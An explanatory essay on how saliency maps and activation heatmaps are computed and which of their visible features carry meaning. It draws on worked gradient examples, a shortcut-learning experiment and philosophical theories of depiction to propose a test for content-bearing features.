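# Which features of saliency maps and activation heatmaps carry meaningful content

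## What these heatmaps are and what it is to read too much into one

A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each part of a single input to a neural network mattered to one of the network's outputs. It is a kind of heatmap, which is a grid of numbers that a program computes from a model and shows as colours, often on top of the input. Most heatmaps are of photographs or scans. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) calls saliency maps the most common form of explanation in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' decisions understandable to people. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes heat maps as one way to make medical imaging models less opaque, since opacity can discourage clinicians from using a helpful model or mislead them into trusting it too much.

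Only some of what is visible in a heatmap carries information about the model. The rest comes from the formula used to compute the map, the architecture of the network or the way the map is drawn. To tell these apart, the reader has to know how the map is made, starting with the classifier.

### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image classifier takes in these numbers and returns one score for each class it knows. The lecture slides in Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025) work through a tiny case: a grey image of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes, cat, dog and ship. The classifier holds one weight per pixel for each class. For "cat" the weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the score is the sum of each pixel times its weight, plus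 a constant of 1.1:

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

With their own weights, "dog" scores 437.9 and "ship" about 61. The answer is the class with the highest score, which is dog. Training adjusts the weights until the right class tends to score highest on labelled examples. A function called softmax can turn scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00.

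Modern networks stack many layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step in between, often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights slides across the image, so a layer's output is a grid with a number for each position. The final score still depends only on the pixels, but a single weight no longer shows a pixel's role. Heatmaps are an attempt to recover something like that pixel-by-pixel reading.

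### Making a heatmap in three steps

Every heatmap takes three steps: choose a quantity, compute it at each position, and draw the results as colours.

For the first step, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the gradient of the class score. Write S for the score of the chosen class and xᵢ for the value of pixel i. The gradient map then holds, for each pixel,

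gᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

evaluated at the image in question. This is a rate: how much the score changes per unit of change in that pixel, while all the other pixels stay as they are. The reasoning behind the choice goes through the linear case. In a classifier like the four-pixel one, the size of a weight is a natural measure of how much a pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights of that approximation.

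Computing a gradient map takes one forward pass through the network, which gives the score, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient for every pixel. A colour photograph yields three gradients per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three. Others keep the signs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual convention as red for pixels that contribute positively to the output and blue for those that suppress it.

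A heatmap also depends on whether it is computed from a class's raw score or its probability. The probability of "dog" can go up because the score for "cat" goes down, so a pixel that affects only the cat score can be highlighted in a map of the dog probability. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores when they generated images typical of a class, because they wanted the process to concentrate on that class rather than raise its probability by lowering the scores of others.

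The gradient map is one kind of attribution map, a heatmap that scores how much each part of the input mattered to one output. Many other formulas can produce such scores. An activation map shows how strongly one internal unit or learned feature responded at each position, whatever the final answer was. (*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a learned feature as a geometric structure in the model's activations that both predicts a concept's presence and has a causal bearing on it.) An attention map shows the weights that a layer of a transformer, a newer type of network, uses to combine information from different positions.

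These are quite different quantities, but the pictures look alike. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) groups gradient-based attributions, activations of learned concepts and attention maps under the heading "heatmap", and describes them all as colour-coded pictures of regional importance. A reader can't tell from the colours alone which quantity a heatmap shows.

### A model with three pixels

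Suppose an image has just three pixels, a, b and c, and a model computes the score

f = 3a − 2b + 0c

The model's gradient map is (3, −2, 0), which in red and blue appears as a strong red square, a somewhat weaker blue square and a blank one. Because the model is linear, the map is the same for every image. For the image a = 0, b = 10, c = 200, the score is −20.

The 3 at pixel a means that raising a by one unit, with b and c fixed, raises the score by 3. It does not mean that a added 3 to the score. In this image a is zero and added nothing, even though its square is the strongest on the map.

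The −2 at pixel b means that raising b by one unit lowers the score by 2. Pixel b accounts for the entire score of −20, yet its mark is the fainter of the two. The minus sign is also easy to misread. It gives the direction the score would move if b were raised, and doesn't indicate whether b is dark or whether something is missing from the scene there.

The 0 at pixel c means that the model's score does not depend on c. It does not mean that c is dark (it is the brightest pixel in the image) or that c holds no information about the class, since a different model might use it. In a deep network, a zero means only that a tiny change to the pixel would not change the score; a large change still might.

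Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between rate and contribution with an investment example. A model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar would add more capital if put into the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Gradient and contribution are both correct measures, but they rank the investments in opposite orders.

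If the three-pixel map dropped signs, its values would be 3, 2 and 0, shown as two bright squares and a dark one. The picture would not show that a and b move the score in opposite directions.

### Three claims a reader may take from one bright spot

*See What I Mean?* (2025), which models how people understand explanations, describes someone looking at a heatmap for a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish. The most prominent red region draws the person's attention first, and the person then interprets it with whatever they know about heatmaps, the model and the data. In that move from redness to interpretation, a reader may make up to three different claims:

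- the quantity claim: the reported quantity, meaning the number that the method computes for a position, is large here;
- the reliance claim: the model relied on this part of the input to reach its answer;
- the world claim: this part matters in the world, for instance because the tissue there is diseased.

The quantity claim needs little more than correct code and a legible colour scale, but the other two need evidence from outside the heatmap. The quantity claim can be true when another is false, as in the earlier example of pixel a, which has the largest gradient but contributes nothing to the score of −20.

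An experiment in the lecture notes *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) separates all three. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles, after adding a white square of 5 × 5 pixels to the top-left corner of every automobile training image. The network learned to rely on the square, classifying 98% of test images correctly when it was present and only 63% when it was absent. A network trained on clean images scored 83.5% with the square and 86.5% without it. Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside that corner.

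| Network | Test images | Gradient map peaks in corner | Grad-CAM peaks in corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | with square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | with square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | without square | 56% | 92% |

Grad-CAM is a coarser map that combines activations from a late layer. When the square is present, the quantity and reliance claims both hold, and the accuracy figures support the reliance claim independently of any map. The world claim fails because white corners have nothing to do with cars. When the square is absent, the peak often still lands on the corner, and a reader who concludes that the network detected something there is mistaken. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, because the map exposes the shortcut even when the square is absent. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn how the network generally behaves,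 though the evidence comes from one small network built for teaching. But the bright corner misleads someone who wants to know what in a particular image led to the network's answer. Few people would take a bright patch to mean that the network relied on the square's absence, though that reading is possible.

A heatmap can also mislead, less obviously, when its bright regions fall on a sensible object. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) recounts an example from an earlier critic of heatmaps, in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" came out very similar for the same image. Each map may be correct about the quantity it measures. But anyone who saw only the husky map would probably have concluded that the highlighted region made the model answer "husky" rather than something else, and the similar flute map undermines that conclusion. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) attributes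 such misreadings to a missing frame of reference, since the picture doesn't show whether it answers "why this class?" or "why this class and not that one?". Readers might not notice the problem because, on Yang and colleagues' theory, people interpret a saliency map by comparing it with the explanation they would have given themselves, and most people would have highlighted the dog.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tested whether game-playing agents rely on what their saliency maps highlight. It changed meaningful things in the game and compared the agents' behaviour with what the maps suggested. The maps did not reliably reflect what caused the behaviour, and the paper recommends using them only to generate hypotheses.

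The world claim can fail even when a model is as good as possible. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has to predict a target Y from two inputs. The first input is X₁ = Y − X₂, and the second, X₂, is a nuisance unrelated to Y. The best linear model adds the two, since X₁ + X₂ = Y. If Y is 1, for example, X₁ is −4 when X₂ is 5 and −8 when X₂ is 9, and the sum is 1 both times. The gradient is 1 for both inputs, so both are equally bright, although X₂ alone gives no information about Y. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. In photographs, lighting or weather could be one.

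The claim that the model relies on X₂ is also awkward here. The model needs X₂ to cancel the nuisance, yet its output is statistically independent of X₂. Haufe and colleagues think such cases call into question the notion of a model "using a feature".

A defender of attribution maps can fairly say that a map describes the model and was never meant to support claims about the world, but users may still draw such claims from it. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a radiologist trusts a cancer diagnosis on hearing that it rested on a patch of tissue that looks cancerous, and might reject the model if the highlights fell elsewhere. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) cites an earlier argument that people who hear that a feature is "important" often assume a real statistical link with the target. It adds that keeping only the top-ranked features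 does not, in general, remove the problem.

Looking more closely at a heatmap will not settle which claims about it are true. In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network classifies a photograph of a dog beside a book as a greyhound with 35% probability. The gradient map highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The chapter describes the Grad-CAM result as senseless but acknowledges that there is no ground truth to check it against, so the network may have responded to the book.

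### Marks and what they mean

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of an ordinary map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to neural networks, where researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for a component of the model and sometimes for the thing in the input, such as a curve, that the component represents.

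In a heatmap, the vehicle is the array of coloured marks and the content is what those marks mean about the model. The distinction applies twice in an activation map, because a red patch stands for a high activation, which may in turn stand for a dog's head. Someone who reads "red" as "the model detected a dog's head here" is making two inferences, and each can be wrong independently of the other.

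A representation always has more properties than its content requires. A road map may draw every motorway as a blue line two millimetres wide. The line's course shows where the road goes, but its width doesn't show how wide the road is. In a heatmap, a content-bearing feature is a visible property that represents something about the reported quantity under the rules for reading the map. Any other visible property is an incidental feature. In the three-pixel map, the difference between red and blue is content-bearing, and the size of the printed squares is incidental. The same feature can be either, depending on the rules. On a heatmap of unsigned values, for example, a change of hue from red to yellow might mark a larger number or might be decoration.

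People can read too much into a heatmap in two ways. They can treat an incidental feature as meaningful, or they can take a meaningful feature to mean more than it does. An example of the second is treating a large gradient as proof that the model relies on those pixels or that they show disease.

The visible properties that invite these mistakes are mostly the following:

- The position of the brightest spot, which people tend to take as the place the answer came from.
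- Relative brightness. A patch that looks twice as bright as another suggests a number twice as large, which is true only on some colour scales.
- Sign, where the map keeps it. Red and blue readily turn into "for" and "against" in a reader's mind.
- The outline of a region. It may follow an object, or it may come from enlarging a coarse grid to the size of the photograph.
- Fine texture, such as the speckle that *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes as typical of raw gradient maps.
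- Edges. Haufe and colleagues note that attribution maps of images often resemble the output of a simple edge detector, a filter that picks out sharp changes in brightness without any trained model.
- Blank areas, where the quantity may be zero, or negative and cut off, or just too small for the colours to show.

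## What theories of pictures say about which marks count

Philosophers of depiction ask what makes a marked surface a picture of something, and which of its visible properties belong to what it represents. They developed their theories for paintings, drawings and photographs. No published work seems to apply these theories to saliency maps, so any conclusion about heatmaps is an inference from the theories.

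### Density and repleteness

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman treated pictures as symbols, like words, maps and musical scores. In *Languages of Art* (1968), he argued that a symbol has meaning only within a system of rules, and that these rules determine which of its properties matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) gives the example of a tailor's swatch, which is a sample of a cloth's colour and texture but not of its size or shape.

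Goodman compared systems of symbols by their density and repleteness. A system is dense if there is always room for a third symbol between any two, so any difference between marks, however small, may change the meaning. A thermometer without gradations is dense, but whole numbers written in digits are not, because no whole number comes between 3 and 4. Repleteness is how many of a symbol's visible properties matter to its meaning.

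On Goodman's account, pictures, maps and many diagrams are all dense, but pictures are more replete, meaning that more of their features matter to what they represent. Goodman compares an electrocardiogram, the line that records a heartbeat, with a drawing by the Japanese artist Hokusai that has exactly the same marks. Only the distances of the line from its starting point matter in the electrocardiogram, while the line's thickness, colour, intensity and contrast with the paper also matter in the drawing. Goodman treated this difference as one of degree and drew no sharp boundary between diagrams and pictures.

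The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) reports two of the objections to this definition of pictures. Digital photographs are pictures, though they consist of a finite number of separate values. A plain outline drawing has fewer meaningful properties than a diagram in which colour also counts, yet most people would call the drawing, not the diagram, a picture. It is still useful to ask how replete a heatmap is, even if repleteness doesn't define pictures well.

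On a bare heatmap, with no photograph underneath, only a cell's position in the grid and its colour matter. The size of the print, the texture of the paper and the thickness of the frame don't. By this measure a heatmap is close to the electrocardiogram, even though its glowing patches and soft edges make it look more like the Hokusai. It also isn't strictly dense. If a program draws with a scale of 256 colours, a cell has 256 possible readings with nothing in between, although few people could tell neighbouring colours apart by eye.

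In one respect, Goodman's theory fits heatmaps better than it fits paintings. Goodman held that rules connect pictures with what they stand for, but he never stated one of these rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on depiction expresses doubt that pictures have any. A heatmap has such a rule, since the colour bar gives the number for each colour and the grid gives each number's position in the input.

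### A heatmap over a photograph

Most published heatmaps combine a diagram with a picture by laying a half-transparent heat layer over a photograph. The photograph is replete, meaning that features such as the shading of fur, the sharpness of an edge and the tint of the light all contribute to what it represents. Only two properties of the heat layer carry meaning, but the reader sees the layer and the photograph in the same patch of colour.

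The arithmetic of blending shows what goes wrong. A program that overlays a heatmap typically computes, for each pixel and each of the three colour channels,

displayed colour = α × heat colour + (1 − α) × photograph colour

where α is the opacity of the heat layer. Take α = 0.5 and a heat colour of pure red, (255, 0, 0), which marks the largest number on the scale. Over white fur, (255, 255, 255), the result is (255, 128, 128), a light pink. Over a black nose, (0, 0, 0), it is (128, 0, 0), a dark red. The number is the same in both places, but a reader who takes a lighter or a deeper colour to mean a larger number will rank one above the other.

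Blending can also hide a difference. Suppose the heat scale runs from black to red. A heat colour of (200, 0, 0) over a black pixel gives (100, 0, 0), and so does a heat colour of (100, 0, 0) over a dark red pixel of (100, 0, 0). Goodman required that each mark in a notation, such as an alphabet, belong to no more than one character. The overlay fails this requirement because one displayed colour can stand for two different numbers. Someone who knows the underlying photograph can sometimes work out which number is meant, and printing the bare heatmap next to the overlay solves the problem.

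### Seeing something in a surface

Goodman's account leaves out the experience of looking. People see things in heatmaps, such as a dog's head in a red patch or a face in the speckle, before they consult any colour bar. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called this kind of experience seeing-in. Someone who sees a landscape in a stained wall is aware at once of the wall's surface and of hills that seem to recede behind it. Marchetti (2025), in *Triangulating Depiction*, reviews evidence that this is a natural capacity of the visual system, which uses much the same cues in pictures as in ordinary sight, including shading and the way one object covers another. A heatmap that shades gradually from blue to red may therefore look like a hill even if nobody intended it to.

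People can see things in stains, so seeing-in can't be enough to make something a picture. Wollheim added a standard of correctness, which determines what a picture represents among the things people can see in it. He held that this standard comes from the maker's intention, so far as the maker succeeds in carrying it out. In Holbein's portrait of Henry VIII, a film-goer may see the actor Charles Laughton, who played the king, but the portrait represents Henry because Holbein meant viewers to see Henry. A stain depicts nothing because it has no maker whose intention could set a standard.

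The standard depends on how the picture was produced, which a viewer cannot tell from its surface. Seeing a dog's head in a red patch of a heatmap is therefore no evidence that the patch represents a dog's head, since a stain could produce the same experience.

In *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, Terrone asks what a picture's standard of correctness does for a viewer, as distinct from where it comes from. Among other things, the standard settles what kind of thing the picture shows, which individual it shows, and which features the viewer should ascribe to that individual. Faces look grey in a black-and-white photograph, but the viewer should not ascribe grey skin to the people in it. Similarly, a viewer of Matisse's *The Green Stripe* should not take the stripe down the face of the painter's wife for a birthmark.

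A heatmap needs a kind, an individual and features. The kind is the quantity shown, such as a gradient or an activation. The individual is the particular network, input and class. In the similar husky and flute maps mentioned earlier, readers could have learned the class only from a label. The rounded edges that come from enlarging a coarse grid are features of the picture, not of the numbers.

### What sets the standard when a machine makes the picture

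Wollheim's appeal to intention works poorly for photographs. If a stranger walks into the frame unnoticed, or the camera goes off by accident, the photograph still depicts whatever was in front of the lens. Newall (2011), in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, concludes that photographs have a different standard from paintings. What a photograph depicts depends causally on what was in front of the camera, so it would not show a stranger if none had been there. Newall covers both paintings and photographs with the rule that a picture's content is the information its method of manufacture can reliably convey about its subject. A painting reliably conveys only what the painter means to convey, whereas a photograph reliably conveys what was in front of the camera, regardless of intention.

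Newall's main example is a set of medical articles about Rembrandt's *Bathsheba*. Several doctors proposed that the model, Hendrickje Stoffels, had breast cancer, tuberculosis or an infection from breastfeeding, based on the shape of her left breast in the painting. Newall thinks they read the painting as if it were a photograph. Rembrandt may have copied a tumour without knowing it, but painters also invent, omit and borrow, so we can't be sure her breast had that shape. Even if it did, the painting depicts the shape and not the disease.

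Others have tried to keep intention as the standard for photographs by attributing it to the camera's designers instead of the photographer. The philosopher Robert Hopkins holds that the designer intends the camera to depict whatever it is pointing at. Abell (2005), in *Pictorial Implicature*, develops a similar idea with the case of a cat that photographs the kitchen stove by knocking a camera off a table. Neither the cat nor the owner intended a photograph, but Abell locates the relevant intention in the people who designed the mechanism to produce depictions. The intention can cover how the picture looks as well as what it shows. An instant camera, for example, has a fixed focus because its designers wanted both near and distant things to be clear.

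Suppose a programmer writes a script that computes gradient maps, and a hospital runs it overnight on 10,000 scans. The programmer intended redder to mean a larger gradient, but did not intend, foresee or look at any individual map. If the standard required an intention about what viewers should see in each particular picture, none of these maps would have a standard. Hopkins's and Abell's versions handle this case better, because the programmer's intention is built into the script as a designer's is built into a camera. Newall's rule also gives a sensible result, which is that each map represents the gradients because the script reliably conveys them.

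Newall argues against Hopkins that people all over the world understand photographs without knowing what any camera designer intended, and would understand them the same way if the early designers had intended something else. The objection is convincing for photographs but much weaker for heatmaps, because nobody can read a heatmap correctly without the key. If the programmer had assigned blue to the largest gradients, readers who took red to mean large would be wrong. A person's choice therefore fixes what the colours mean, and the causal process determines whether a given map has the colours that choice calls for.

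The two views differ on how to judge the output of a faulty program. Suppose a script is meant to compute gradients for "dog" but, because of an error in counting the classes, always computes them for "ship". If the programmer's intention determines what a map represents, each map is an inaccurate picture of the dog gradients. If a map represents whatever the method reliably conveys, each one is an accurate picture of the ship gradients, and only the caption is wrong. Most programmers would say the maps are wrong, which fits the intention view better. Newall's view is more useful to someone who finds the mistake a year later and wants to know how the stored maps can still be used.

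### The stick figure

A reader who knows the standard must still apply it to what is visible, and what one sees in a picture can differ widely from what the picture represents. In a stick-figure drawing, one sees a being with a blank round head, limbs like wires and no hands. But the drawing represents an ordinary person, and nobody concludes that the person is thin. Hopkins calls this "separation seeing-in".

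Hopkins thinks that viewers use three kinds of background knowledge to work out what a picture depicts. They know what the world contains, so they don't expect people to have wires for limbs. They know that pictures usually show things much like real ones. And they know what each method of picture-making can and can't do, so they don't expect a few pencil lines to render solid flesh. Brown (2010), in *Seeing things in pictures*, discusses Hopkins's example of a pencil study by Alfred Stevens, in which a viewer might see a partly transparent youth with strands of something running across his arm. The viewer works out that Stevens drew a normal youth in a loose style.

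Abell agrees that such knowledge helps but doubts that it is enough. Artists sometimes draw transparent men, so knowing that none exist can't show that a particular artist didn't draw one. A theory therefore has to explain when viewers may use their knowledge of the world to correct what they see, and how they can tell. Abell's answer draws on Paul Grice's philosophy of language, in which a listener works out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is trying to communicate something suitable. Viewers likewise assume that a picture's maker chose an appropriate subject and wanted them to recognise the choice.

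Marco Arienti's *Some Concerns with Experientialism about Depiction* (European Society for Aesthetics, 2018) raises a related problem for every theory that starts from the viewer's experience. A viewer can see many things in a drawing of a sea otter in the style of the Haida, an Indigenous people of the Pacific Northwest, including an eel, a snake and a frisbee. The viewer's background knowledge is supposed to pick out the otter, but something has to select the relevant knowledge. If looking at the drawing could do that, it could presumably have picked out the otter directly. If it can't, the viewer seems to need to know the subject already to choose the knowledge that identifies it. Arienti concludes that seeing a person in a stick figure requires prior familiarity with how stick figures represent people, which is knowledge of a practice.

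Arienti's argument also applies to heatmaps, where the practice is less familiar and choosing the wrong background knowledge does more damage. Suppose a warm patch covers a dog's head and part of the fence behind it. A reader who treats the patch like a stick figure will use what they know about dogs, dismiss the fence as imprecise drawing, and conclude that the network responded to the head. This correction is right for a stick figure because whoever drew it relied on viewers to know what people look like, but a heatmap isn't made with that expectation. The fence may be exactly what the network responded to, as the white square was in Birchfield's experiment with cats and cars.

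A reader who knows that the program enlarged a coarse grid to the size of the photograph will also distrust the edge of the patch, but will conclude that the map doesn't settle whether the fence mattered. Abell's question thus has a fairly clear answer for heatmaps. Readers may use what they know about how the map was made to correct what they see in it. They may use what they know about dogs to recognise what lies under a patch, but not to decide where the patch should have been. Grice's assumption about suitable communication doesn't help them here, because the map came from a rule the programmer chose, and nobody decided what this particular map would show.

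Blank areas raise the same issue. Brown disagrees with Hopkins about the upper leg in the Stevens drawing, which has little shading. Brown argues that, given what pencil drawings are like, the missing shading means the artist left the leg unfinished, and that a viewer who sees a transparent leg there is seeing it wrongly. A blank part of a heatmap may likewise be a place where the program drew nothing, and a reader can tell only from the rules for that map whether that means a value of zero.

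### Resemblance and recognition

Two other families of theories lead to different conclusions about heatmaps. According to resemblance theories, pictures share visible properties with what they depict. John Hyman's version uses occlusion shape, the flat outline an object presents from a given point of view. A round coin seen at an angle has an elliptical occlusion shape, so by Hyman's principle the part of a picture that depicts the coin from that angle must have the same shape.

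A gradient has no colour, and no outline from any point of view. So on Hyman's theory the heat layer can't depict the gradients, though the photograph beneath it depicts a dog. The layer would still represent the gradients, much as a graph represents prices. The theory also explains why the layer misleads people so easily. A patch that happens to have the outline of a dog has the one property that would make it a picture of a dog if someone had drawn it.

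Recognition theories hold that a picture of something triggers the same abilities that viewers use to recognise the thing itself. Flint Schier argued that this is why people can understand new pictures without lessons. Someone who can make out a drawing of a cat, and who knows what dogs look like, can make out a drawing of a dog. Knowing the French word for "cat" doesn't help in the same way with the French word for "dog". Heatmaps seem to fall between pictures and words, because a reader must learn the colour bar but can then read any number of new maps that use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on depiction mentions guitar tablature, a notation that shows where to put the fingers, as a system of conventional signs that seems to work similarly. Being able to read new heatmaps easily therefore doesn't show that they are pictures, or that readers understand what the numbers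 measure.

Dominic Lopes combines recognition with a different standard of correctness, under which viewers understand a picture only if they correctly identify the source of its information. A gradient map has at least two sources, because in a deep network the gradient at a pixel depends on both the network's weights and the photograph. If the lines in the map follow the edges in the photograph, the photograph is a source of those lines, and by Lopes's standard the map seems to be partly a picture of those edges.

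Newall objects that the source of a picture's information may not be its subject. Michelangelo painted the Libyan Sibyl on the Sistine Chapel ceiling from drawings of a male model, and the model's build is probably still visible, but the fresco depicts only the Sibyl. This objection depends on the fresco being made by hand, because Newall accepts that a photograph of the model would have depicted him. A gradient map is closer to a photograph, so Newall's rule would also seem to count the edges of the input photograph as content, unless something else establishes that the map's subject is the gradient, as the caption and colour bar do in practice.

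### Images that nobody intended

In *Depiction and synthetic images*, Masotti (2026) argues that AI-generated images are strong counterexamples to the view that a picture depicts an object only if its maker had a relevant intention about that object. Masotti considers three responses and finds none satisfactory. The first is to drop intention from the theory, but theories without it also face serious counterexamples from AI-generated images. The second is to look for a different intention, perhaps elsewhere in the process, but Masotti doubts that the candidates are plausible. The third is to hold that AI-generated images depict nothing, which avoids the counterexamples but has consequences that are hard to accept, including for ethics.

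Like synthetic images, heatmaps can be made without anyone intending a particular one to show anything, which is a problem for theories of pictures that rely on intention. Heatmaps are an easier case because the formula for a gradient map determines which number belongs at each position, while no formula in an image generator determines whether a synthetic image depicts a certain object. A test for heatmaps therefore doesn't need a theory of intention, provided that it includes the formula and the key.

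### A test for visible features

The theories suggest two conditions. A visible feature of a heatmap is content-bearing if it meets both:

- The rule condition: under the rules for reading the map, a difference in this feature counts as a difference in meaning.
- The causal condition: the process that made the map ties the feature to the reported quantity. If the numbers had been different, the feature would have differed in the way that the rules lead a reader to expect, and while the numbers stay the same, so does the feature.

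The rule condition comes from Goodman and the causal condition from Newall, whose account of photographs relies on the same kind of dependence. A feature that fails either condition is incidental. The philosopher John Kulvicki uses that word for the brown colour of a sepia photograph, which is not part of what the photograph represents.

| Visible feature | Rule condition | Causal condition | Content-bearing? |
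|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a cell on a bare heatmap, with the correct colour bar | met | met | yes |
| The same colour, with a colour bar from another map | met | not met | no |
| A face that someone sees in the speckle | not met | met | no |
| How light or dark an overlay looks at one spot | unclear | not met, as the photograph also changes it | no |
| Printed size of the cells | not met | not met | no |

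A mark can depend causally on the gradients without carrying meaning. The face in the speckle depends entirely on them, but no rule for reading gradient maps gives faces a meaning, so it means no more than the face in the stained wall. When the colour bar is wrong, the rules still assign a number to every colour, but the numbers are false.

A patch with a dog-like outline is made up of high-value cells, and the rules give a meaning to each cell's position and colour. On a bare map drawn at its true resolution, the outline therefore carries content because it marks where the high values stop. This doesn't imply that the patch represents a dog, since the rules don't link shapes to animals.

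A feature can also carry content at one scale but not at another. If a program enlarges a grid of 7 × 7 numbers to cover a photograph 224 pixels wide, each number covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Whether a bright patch appears in the left or right half of the photograph depends on the numbers, but a bend three pixels wide in the patch's edge comes from the enlargement. If the network had produced the same 49 numbers for a different photograph, the bend would have been there too.

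### Where the theories disagree about the test

Goodman would accept the rule condition but had little to say about the causal one. He asked how symbols refer within a system and left historians and anthropologists to explain how the system arose. That division of labour may be reasonable for paintings, but it leaves out too much for heatmaps. A map drawn from random numbers has the same colour bar as one drawn from a network, so the two are equally meaningful by the rule condition alone.

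Newall would probably say that the causal condition comes first. In his account, people adopt their reading rules because those rules suit what a method can reliably convey, and a community that read photographs differently would find them far less useful. That is plausible for photography, which people have practised for nearly two centuries. Heatmaps are much more recent, and nothing guarantees that people now read them in a way that suits what the methods convey. If a method does not reliably convey what people read in a feature, the test classes that feature as incidental, however many people read it as meaningful.

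Wollheim and Abell would object that the rules depend on intention, since a colour bar means something only because someone meant it to. A defender of the test can accept this, because applying the test requires knowing what the rules are, not what gives them their authority. The source of that authority matters mostly in cases like the faulty script, where the programmer's intention and the running code support different rules. On Hyman's view, the test isn't about depiction, since it would sort the marks of a graph just as well. A defender can accept this too.

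Brown disagrees about what to do with the features that fail, arguing that separation seeing-in is present in almost all attentive looking at pictures and that viewers lose something if they suppress it. In Ghirlandaio's portrait of Giovanna Tornabuoni, the skin looks slightly wooden. A viewer who ignores this effect misses part of the painter's style, even though he wasn't ascribing wooden skin to her. This aesthetic reason doesn't apply to heatmaps, but their incidental features are worth looking at for a different reason. Grice distinguished what people mean by a sign from what he called natural meaning, as when clouds mean rain. Square blocks in a heatmap can have natural meaning, because they may be a sign that the method worked on a coarse grid and that small details in the map therefore can't be trusted.

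## How much detail an image asserts: the case of brain scans

A content-bearing feature can still carry more detail than anyone means to claim. The exact edge of a bright region, for example, may follow from the numbers even though the people who publish the image base no conclusions on it. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this problem mostly in brain scans, which look a lot like heatmaps, with coloured patches on a grey background. Most of these images come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow while a person performs a task.

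### Floors and ceilings

Kulvicki (2009), in *Knowing with Images*, asks why some representations give up their information more easily than others that carry just as much. A list of numbers and a coloured image can record the same temperatures across a surface, but it is much easier to see in the image which side is warmer. For Kulvicki, a representation makes a piece of information immediately available if it meets three conditions:

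- Extractability: some property of the marks carries that piece of information and nothing more specific. On a weather radar image, the redness of a region gives the intensity of the storm and leaves its location to the region's position. If someone named the whole data set "Ralph", the name would stand for all the temperatures at once, but no part of it would give any one of them.
- Syntactic salience: the property stands out to the people who use the representation. If every temperature has its own shade of red, a reader will struggle to find the places between 98 and 102 degrees, because people are bad at recognising particular shades. Red for that range and green for the rest would make them obvious.
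- Semantic salience: readers can easily learn what the property stands for. Five levels of brightness can stand for five temperature ranges in order. If the brightest stood for the middle range, the image would be very hard to read.

Extractability depends only on the representation and its content. Both kinds of salience come in degrees and vary with the reader's eyesight and training.

The floor of a representation is the most specific information it carries about some quantity. Its ceiling is the most abstract information a reader can get from it without first working out specific values. A thermal image has a high ceiling because the reader can see that one region is warmer than another without working out the temperature of either. If the temperatures are given as a list of numerals, the reader must look them up before comparing the regions, so the list has a low ceiling.

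Kulvicki's appendix illustrates this with sixteen temperatures between 0 and 6. They start as a list of triples such as (1, 1, 0) and (4, 4, 6), each giving two coordinates and a temperature. Arranging the temperatures in a square raises the ceiling, because temperatures from neighbouring points on the surface are now next to each other on the page. Kulvicki then colours the numerals green for 0 to 2, yellow for 3, red for 4 and 5, and purple for 6, which might mark safe, borderline, dangerous and critical temperatures. This raises the ceiling again but leaves the floor unchanged, because every numeral is still there. The last step removes the numerals and keeps only the colours.

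| Row | With numerals | With colours only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 2, 3 | green, green, green, yellow |
| 2 | 2, 2, 3, 4 | green, green, yellow, red |
| 3 | 3, 3, 4, 5 | yellow, yellow, red, red |
| 4 | 3, 4, 4, 6 | yellow, red, red, purple |

Without the numerals, the picture conveys less detail. Yellow and purple cells still show exact values, because each of those colours stands for a single value. But a green cell could now be 0, 1 or 2, and a red cell could be 4 or 5. With five green cells and five red ones, 3⁵ × 2⁵ = 7,776 different grids of whole numbers would produce the same picture. The reader can no longer tell that the top left corner is the coldest place. The visible boundaries are also a poor guide to the size of a change. In the top row, the step from 0 to 2 is invisible, while the smaller step from 2 to 3 appears as a change of colour. Kulvicki sees no harm in this if the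 reader cares only about the four categories.

The conclusion of an fMRI study is often just that some area of the brain was more active during one task than during another. It usually doesn't depend on the exact shape of the coloured region or the exact size of the difference. Kulvicki suggests printing a second, coarser image beside the detailed one, whose most specific content matches the written conclusion. This second image would consist of a few large areas of uniform colour. Kulvicki thinks researchers may avoid such images because they look cartoonish, and people don't expect to learn about a complicated world from cartoons.

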